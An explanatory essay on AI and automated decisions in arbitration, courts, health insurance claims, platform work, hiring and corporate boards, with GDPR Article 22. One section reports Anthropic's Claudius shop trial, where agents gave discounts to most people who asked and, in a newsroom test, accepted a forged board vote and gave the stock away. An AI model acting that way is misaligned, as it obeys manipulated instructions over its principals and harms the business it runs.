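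## AI-written rulings and AI arbitrators

A judge who uses a risk score still writes the decision, but a language model can write the decision itself. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a large institution that runs private proceedings in which two sides agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, called an award, instead of going to court. Since late 2025 it has offered an "AI arbitrator" that drafts the award, which a human arbitrator then signs.

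### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 to two-party construction disputes without live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

Suppose a subcontractor says that a builder owes her $80,000 for extra work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), and the workflow described in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, her case would go roughly like this:

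1. She files her claim online and pays $2,500. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses but their contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary procedure.
2. Each side uploads its arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
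4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. He edits its summaries of the key issues and comments on its analysis of each one.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

Both sides consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision" when they choose this process. Nothing takes effect until a person signs, so this is consultation. But the arbitrator starts from a finished answer, and the AI also summarised the evidence for him. Its summary may have left out the email in which the builder approved the extra work.

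The parties' comments are a good safeguard against such omissions, because the subcontractor has $80,000 at stake and so has good reason to notice a missing email. But the comments don't protect against bad reasoning, since the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. After the award, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

The arbitrator is therefore the only check on the reasoning. He must be impartial and diligent, and the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes him responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. The rules set no minimum time for this and do not expressly require him to read the evidence before he reads the draft. The $2,500 covers his pay and the AAA's costs, so at $500 an hour, even the whole sum would pay for only five hours of his time.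 Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would want to know in each case whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA could presumably work this out by comparing the drafts with the signed awards.

By March 2026 the system had produced no awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but it published similar figures from early testing before the launch. It has also said that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised time saving. None of these figures measures the quality of the awards.

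The AAA has since sought to make the system easier to try. The rules in force since February 2026 let parties choose an award that is only advisory. A separate tool, the Resolution Simulator, gives one party a non-binding forecast based on that party's own documents.

Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend its AI arbitrator eventually to consumer and employment disputes. Consent would mean less in those disputes. Either company in a construction dispute can refuse the AI arbitrator, but an employee might find that she accepted it in a contract she signed on her first day.

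### Where courts have drawn the line

China's Supreme People's Court took the firmest position. In a December 2022 opinion, it said that AI may assist judges but never decide in their place, however far the technology advances, and that the judge remains responsible for the ruling. But the same opinion encourages software that flags rulings that depart from those in similar cases. If judges have to explain each departure, that could weaken the rule in practice, as it could with risk scores.

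Brazil, with roughly 80 million pending cases, is more permissive. Under a 2025 resolution of its National Council of Justice, judges may use generative AI to help draft decisions if they review the text and take responsibility for it. The resolution bans systems whose results the user cannot review or change.

In England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name, under judicial guidance reissued in October 2025. The guidance suggests using AI for tasks such as summarising text, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges generally do not have to disclose their preparatory work, so the losing side may never learn that a judge consulted a chatbot. India may go further than guidance. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2026) reports that its Supreme Court produced draft regulations on 3 June 2026.

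Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it had ever had a project, or even an ambition, to have an AI system decide legal claims. The often-repeated story that Estonia has a robot judge comes from a 2019 article in *Wired*, which reported that the ministry wanted such a system for claims of less than €7,000.

The closest real example is the older, much simpler software that issues payment orders in German courts. A creditor fills in a form, and the software produces the order without anyone checking whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object. If she does nothing, the creditor can go on to have the debt enforced.

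This is delegation, and like Robodebt it treats silence as agreement. But a German debtor can stop the order by objecting, without giving reasons or finding old payslips. A creditor who still wants the money then has to prove the claim before a judge. A government could safely automate quite a lot of decisions on those terms, provided people receive the letters notifying them.

### An order with invented quotations

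In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. The state's lawyers noticed the errors, and he replaced the order. In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October, Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, which went out before the usual checks. He now has a second clerk review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, also withdrew a ruling in July, after an intern used ChatGPT for research.

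In interim guidance issued on 31 July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office cautioned against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and asked users to verify its output. Individual courts set their own policies.

Arbitration awards have also been challenged over the use of AI. A Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. In the United States, the game developer James LaPaglia asked a court in 2025 to annul an award that he alleges AI helped write. When Reynolds described the case in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, no American court had yet ruled on whether such use of AI was sufficient grounds for annulment.

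Invented quotations are the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can look them up. Law360 asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if the award contained none. As models improve and invent less, rubber-stamping will probably continue after the evidence of it has disappeared.

### What judges and models follow

Two experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran compare language models with judges. Both experiments repeat earlier studies in which American federal judges decided an invented case from a full set of documents.

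The first, from Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), is an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Half of the 31 judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. In some versions of the case, the defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation. In others, he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His later conduct was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

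The judges were still influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was. When the precedent supported the conviction, all of them upheld the conviction of the unrepentant man, but only about 40% upheld that of the sympathetic one. OpenAI's GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 96% of its runs for one defendant and 100% for the other. The judges' percentages are based on only about eight judges for each version of the case, and the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. Still, the pattern is striking because no judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons.

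Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should be too, but the defendant's character still made no significant difference to its rulings. Sympathy did affect some newer models' rulings, though nearly always less than precedent did.

The second experiment, from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), uses a more ordinary case. A woman is badly hurt in a car driven by a friend, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she gets the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which law applies. In some versions, the case is heard in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it is heard in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.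 *Silicon Formalism* takes this to be the state where both people lived.

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' decisions followed a pattern. They applied the cap in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under the loose standard than under the firm rule, so they seem to have disliked it. In real cases, they would also have had law clerks and more than 50 minutes.

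Posner and Saran doubt that all the departures were errors. The South Dakota standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and one judge made a reasonable argument for Kansas law because the rental car, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. If that reading was permissible, the gap between judges and models is smaller than it appears in the table.

### Consistency, cost and delay

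People in the same position should get the same ruling, but the experiments suggest they often don't. Judging by the results for each version of the car accident, two human judges given the same case papers would have agreed only about 70% of the time. GPT-5's rulings on the same case papers never differed in 200 runs.

That advantage holds only while everyone uses the same model. In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Federico Ast and two colleagues tested this on 99 real customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to what human jurors had decided. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reversed 10 of those 14 customer wins and 1 of the company's, leaving customers with 5. At that rate, customers would win about 900 fewer of 10,000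 such disputes after the upgrade.

The newer version more consistently required customers to prove their claims, which a lawyer might well prefer, but neither side had asked for a different standard of proof. Ast and his colleagues want the parties to know which model and version decides their case, and they suggest using panels of several models. They run Kleros, a company that settles disputes with panels of human jurors, so they have a commercial interest in panels. A panel would average out differences between the models, but it wouldn't correct a bias they all share.

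Cost and delay are stronger arguments for AI rulings in small claims than in large ones. A subcontractor who is owed $5,000 may get no ruling if a lawyer would cost more than that, so the alternative to an AI ruling is often no ruling. The AAA's fee would still take half of her claim. Removing the human arbitrator would make the service cheaper, and as the AI's drafts improve, customers with small disputes may ask why they are paying for a human.

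Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes where the rules are mechanical and widely accepted, with human judges reviewing the results. They are more sceptical about the rest of a judge's work. In *Judge AI* they argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professional judges because its decisions resembled those of law students in the same experiment. This argument is weak because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm and still be worse at almost everything else in the job.

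### Reasons, legitimacy and new law

The loser of a court case is owed an explanation, so that she can see that someone considered her argument and know what to challenge on appeal. Critics of machine rulings object that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, though the war crimes experiment suggests that the same is true of judges. With a model, unlike a judge, an auditor can change the defendant's nationality, run the file again and see whether the ruling changes. This helps the loser only if someone she trusts has access to the model.

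Voters influence the courts through elections and appointments, and Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept an AI judge as legitimate if they had no such influence over it. Human judges also disagree because their experiences and values differ, which may be useful in a society that disagrees about justice. Using the same model in every court would settle those disagreements in one direction.

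Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that AI should strengthen individual judges rather than automate the decisions of a central authority. They accept judges choosing their own AI tools but worry about a technology company running one dominant product for the whole judiciary. Their examples include Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who asks AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in a statute. Daniel Ho of Stanford warns in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that a chatbot is not a "lookup engine for American English", because its developers have trained and tuned its answers.

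The condition conflicts with the main argument for machine rulings. If every judge picks a different model, a litigant's result may depend on the judge's software as well as on the judge. If they all use one model, rulings become more uniform, but whoever updates it can change the outcome of thousands of cases at once. A court system has to decide how much uniformity to give up to limit that power. It could, for instance, let judges choose their research tools but require a fixed, published model version for routine claims.

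Courts also make law when they decide cases that existing rules handle badly. The judges who avoided the Kansas damages cap took part in the original experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down because it violated the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected such caps. A model that always applies the rule as written would give litigants more certainty, but people would be less likely to learn from its rulings that the rule is unjust. Judges who quietly avoid a rule don't improve the law much either. The Kansas Supreme Court improved it by rejecting the cap openly, with reasons that other courts could examine.

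In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt expects AI to write, interpret and administer law. He thinks this will challenge theories that legal institutions are legitimate because of their human origins, although people and AI may end up shaping the law together. It would also complicate making AI safe by having it obey human law, if AI had helped write that law. An appeal court that adopted a model's reasoning would bind later judges to it, whereas a private arbitration award in a construction dispute generally binds only the two companies involved. Arbitration is therefore a less risky place to try out AI rulings.

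## Insurance claims, dismissals and board votes

Either company in a construction dispute can refuse to let an AI system draft the ruling. Patients cannot refuse when their insurer uses software to review their care, and neither can drivers when Uber's software flags their accounts for fraud. Company directors can approve the use of such software on other people, but so far they have not handed their own board votes to AI.

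### How UnitedHealth predicted a discharge date

Millions of older Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer generally gains when it spends less on care. One large expense is nursing facility care for patients who have left hospital, which may last for weeks.

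UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020 to manage such stays. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of 6 million. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay, according to *Finalist*, a collection of Ross and Herman's (2023) reporting for the health news site STAT.

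UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, gives the company's account of what happens next:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the prediction to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing the stay.
2. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. Coordinators cannot deny care.
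3. The doctor examines the patient's records and decides whether Medicare's criteria still cover the stay.

NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 doctors. UnitedHealth says the doctors do not rely on nH Predict and that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. By this account, people use the software only for information.

Ross and Herman found internal documents that suggest it did more. In 2022 naviHealth told coordinators to keep their patients' combined stays within 3% of the predicted total, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. One coordinator had 27 patients, one of whom the software predicted would stay 17 days. If it had predicted 17 days for all of them, the coordinator could have added fewer than five days in total, which a single case of pneumonia could use up.

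Former coordinators said they risked dismissal if they missed the target. UnitedHealth replied that it based the target on company-wide data, used several other measures of performance and did not apply the target to individual patients. It also said it did not give employees incentives to use the tool to deny care.

Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor may make every denial while coordinators under pressure decide which patients to refer and what to recommend. There is also some evidence that a doctor saw the prediction. In 2019 a naviHealth medical director cited an estimate of 16.6 days in concluding that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter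 had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case does not show what UnitedHealth's doctors do now.

### What the reversal rates mean

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) identifies this allegation as the source of the 90% error rate that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct.

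Other figures for Medicare Advantage are more informative because more people appealed.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the lawsuit alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| All advance-approval requests, 2023 | 12% | over 80% | about 10% |
| Nursing-facility admissions at 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The last row comes from the HHS inspector general's report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, as summarised by PALTmed (2026). Some reversals may reflect new medical records rather than a bad first decision. Even so, the insurers eventually approved about one in six of the admissions they had denied, and nobody checked the 82% of denials that went unchallenged.

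According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), naviHealth handled half of these admission requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves. In July, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that it had reversed 99.7% of the admission denials that people appealed. UnitedHealth says coordinators had already stopped using nH Predict for admissions, in which case these figures don't measure its effect.

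UnitedHealthcare also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The company says it has never used nH Predict for those hospitals. If so, something else explains the high denial rate there, and removing the software from nursing-facility decisions might not reduce denials much.

A plausible explanation is that the insurer can profit from its errors, as the agency behind Robodebt could. If an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 stays that would each cost $10,000, and 18% of the patients appeal and win, it pays for 180 stays and saves $8.2 million on the other 820, before the cost of handling the appeals.

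Winning an appeal may not end the dispute either. Ross and Herman report that Gloria Bent twice won appeals against decisions to stop paying for her husband's rehabilitation after brain surgery. A third denial arrived a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. Her husband came home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day.

### Cigna's one-second reviews

Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is simpler than nH Predict. It checks whether Cigna accepts the billed treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim goes into a batch for a company doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

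A doctor cannot even open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A person formally approved each denial, but the matching rule determined the outcome. Cigna says the program speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also says the reviews don't stop anyone getting care because they happen after treatment, though a denial can still leave the patient with the bill.

The plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuit allege that Cigna rejected claims without the individual review that California law already required. Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services go through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, allowing the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's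 Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

It is hard for patients to prove that a particular program denied their claim, because the insurer has the records. In one lawsuit, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) about the timetable. Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from that month left two named plaintiffs in the case.

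### A broken promise of human review

The UnitedHealth case began in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In its March *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota treats the company's use of nH Predict as central to whether it broke that promise. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how coordinators' performance was judged, how its internal AI board supervised the tool and whether developers designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions,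 but it may keep the source code and data private. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for human review and did not get it (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). If a court accepts this theory, members could recover money without each proving that a denial was medically wrong. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on prices filed with regulators, and the plaintiffs oppose the request. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

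### Laws that require a clinician

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified clinician must make that decision. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data. Texas has banned automated systems from making such denials, and an Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial and exercise independent judgment.

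These laws let insurers automate approvals, which is sensible because a patient whose treatment is approved has little to complain about. Members do, however, pay for wasteful care through their premiums. It is harder to ensure that clinicians actually review denials. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time, so a regulator who wants to prove that a doctor merely clicked "deny" will need the insurer's computer logs. State laws also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law governs. Federal rules require a qualified professional to review those plans' medical denials, and UnitedHealth says its doctors do this.

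Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required advance approval before 1 January 2026, when it began a trial called WISeR. Technology companies use AI to review requests for selected services in six states, which KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* lists as Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial is due to last six years, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Kaizen Automation, a software vendor, explains in a guide to the rules that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

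The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, so they have a reason to refuse requests. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that auditors paid in a similar way once caused a large backlog of appeals. It adds that a provider can appeal a WISeR refusal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A hospital that does not want to risk an unpaid operation may not perform it, and then no appeal appears in the statistics.

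In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a doctor reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The doctors therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed the first stage, or 58%, so they were clearly not rubber-stamping refusals. However, the 58% isn't an override rate if the software was passing doubtful requests to a person rather than recommending refusal, which it may have been. The figures also cover only a short period in one state.

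Reviews can harm patients by delaying care, even when it is eventually approved. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office, which opposes the trial, found longer waits at 16 hospitals in Washington state. The trial may end early, since Congress could repeal it and a separate bill would ban it.

### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

Uber can end a driver's income by deactivating their account. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts were deactivated for alleged fraud went to court in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that specialists in Kraków, Poland, investigated before deciding. A lower court accepted this in 2021.

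The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown its human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what its staff contributed or what qualified them to judge the evidence, and it had not given the drivers a chance to tell their side before deactivating them. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions under data protection law and ordered Uber to explain them. Uber maintained that its human review was meaningful. Later that year, a Dutch court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

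The ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which can record how long a reviewer in Kraków spends on a driver's file, something the driver cannot know. Talking to the driver would also have given the reviewer information that the software lacked. For example, a trip might look fraudulent because the passenger changed destination, and the driver may be the only person who can explain that.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, turns much of this into a general duty. It covers companies that organise work through apps or websites, including work by self-employed people, and sets these rules:

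- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract.
- The company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- It must employ enough reviewers with the training, competence and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so.
- Workers can ask for a review, and the company must reply within two weeks.
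- At least every two years, the company must evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, with their representatives taking part.

The protection for reviewers addresses the pressure that naviHealth's former coordinators described. However, a company could still reward reviewers for speed, and the protection doesn't apply to reviewers who never override the software. The two-week deadline is also long for a driver who has rent to pay and no income until the company replies.

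### Rejected before anyone read the application

Job applicants know even less than drivers do about what happened to them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023.

Workday says its customers, not its software, make hiring decisions. In 2024 the judge let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated candidate screening to it. If that argument succeeds, software vendors in other fields could also be held liable for decisions they say their customers make.

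In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action. In her view, the system's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). Applicants aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, Wiggins Childs (2026).

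Workday argued in January that federal age discrimination law does not let applicants sue over "disparate impact", HR Dive reports. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice excludes many more people from one group than from others. The argument did not end the case. The law firm Duane Morris describes a further ruling in June 2026 on Workday's motion to dismiss, but that ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

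Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has stepped back. The employment discrimination agency had supported Mobley, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### Why a director has to be a person

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of public companies. Britain lets one company serve as a director of another but requires at least one human director. An AI system is neither a person nor a company, so it cannot hold any of these positions.

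A director owes the company duties of care and loyalty. If she breaches them, a court can order her to pay damages or ban her from running companies. An AI system has no money or career to lose. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and Delaware directors cannot send someone else to vote for them. Directors may still take advice, and Delaware protects those who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care.

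Courts have occasionally punished directors for rubber-stamping decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. Two hours is 6,000 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim, though selling a company is much more complicated than checking a bill. No court has applied anything like the *Van Gorkom* standard to the denial of a medical claim.

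### Three AI board members

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed data on life-science companies and recommended investments. The firm treated it as an observer, and it was not legally a director. But the human directors agreed not to make any investment that VITAL opposed. This gave it something like a veto, though the directors could have dropped the agreement at any meeting.

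International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced an AI system called Aiden Insight in 2024. The company described it as a non-voting board observer that would analyse data and advise at meetings.

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board. The country's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, so unless the fund has an exemption, SKAI's vote is only advice that the other directors can choose to count. No public record shows that SKAI's vote has changed a decision.

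None of the three systems had a vote with clear legal effect. VITAL probably had the most real authority, though its technology was the least impressive, because the other board members had promised not to go ahead without it. An AI adviser could gain the same kind of power without any announcement if directors became reluctant to explain to shareholders why they had ignored it.

### Claude runs a shop

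In spring 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI could run a small business, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, a version of Anthropic's Claude model managed a fridge of snacks and drinks at the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers over Slack, the office messaging service. People at Andon Labs did the physical work.

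Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but was bad at making money. It turned down $100 for drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and gave discounts to nearly everyone who asked. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

A later version used newer models and gave Claudius an AI chief executive. The shop did better, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When The Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom, reporters forged documents in which a board suspended the chief executive's authority. The agents accepted the forgery, gave the stock away and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

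Current models are far more capable, so those losses are a poor guide to how well AI would run a shop now. The forged board vote points to a problem partly separate from business sense. An AI manager needs a reliable way to know whose instructions it must follow, which a chat message doesn't provide.

### Cost, liability or power

Companies save the most by automating decisions they make in huge numbers. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 72 doctors working full time for two months. A board makes far fewer decisions, and replacing ten directors would save a large company very little compared with the cost of one bad acquisition. Cost is therefore a good explanation for why companies automate claims before board votes. It doesn't explain why insurers tolerate initial decisions that they reverse in 95% of appeals,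 because an insurer that paid for its own mistakes would want to know why its reviewers were so often wrong.

Liability explains why a person still signs off on claim denials and dismissals. Pointing to a doctor's signature helped Cigna argue that a person had decided, and sign-off by a team in Kraków did the same for Uber. Liability is a less convincing explanation for why directors keep their votes. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, and insurance covers much of the remaining risk. Few directors of large companies ever pay out of their own pockets.

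How carefully anyone checks a decision seems to depend most on the power of the person affected. UnitedHealthcare's denials of admission stood unless patients appealed, and those who appealed nearly always won. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, but more than a few of the others would probably have won too. Uber's drivers needed a union and two rounds in court to get an explanation. Trans Union's shareholders, who had much more money at stake, won a settlement of about $23.5 million from the board, even though it had held a meeting on the decision.

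Directors also decide what their company automates, and they are unlikely to automate their own jobs first. Coordinators, drivers and patients have no vote in those decisions, but shareholders elect the directors and might press for AI on boards if companies that followed its advice earned consistently higher profits. They could get most of what they wanted without changing the law, by electing people who promised to vote as the AI recommended.

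## The legal right to a human decision

People who have no say in whether an institution uses software in their cases depend on the rights the law gives them afterwards. European and British data protection law gives the strongest rights to people whose cases no human really decided. If an official refuses someone's claim on an AI system's advice, that person can often demand much less, and may never learn that AI was involved.

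### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or a benefit would count, but choosing which advert to show someone usually wouldn't. There are three exceptions:

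- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Under the second, her safeguards depend on the law that authorised the decision.

A bank cannot avoid the article just by having a clerk click "approve". Under guidance that European privacy regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber applied much the same test to its fraud team.

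The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

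The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have nobody useful to ask about her score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced it and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court placed the legal duties on SCHUFA, which had real authority, even though the bank had formal authority.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data were used and how. A formula alone would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

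*SCHUFA* therefore extends Article 22 to some decisions in which software only advises. It is unclear how strongly the person deciding must rely on the advice for Article 22 to apply. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, since a loan officer might have reached the same decisions without the score. Testing for reliance would require comparing cases with and without the score, as in the Wisconsin trial of bail advice, and few customers could get a bank to do that.

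### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which an organisation may make decisions using software alone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

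The proposal would also have settled whether a company may automate decisions that people could make. An online lender that receives 50,000 applications a month, for example, could hire people to decide them, so on a strict reading automation is convenient but not "necessary" for the contract. The Commission's version would have let the lender automate them anyway.

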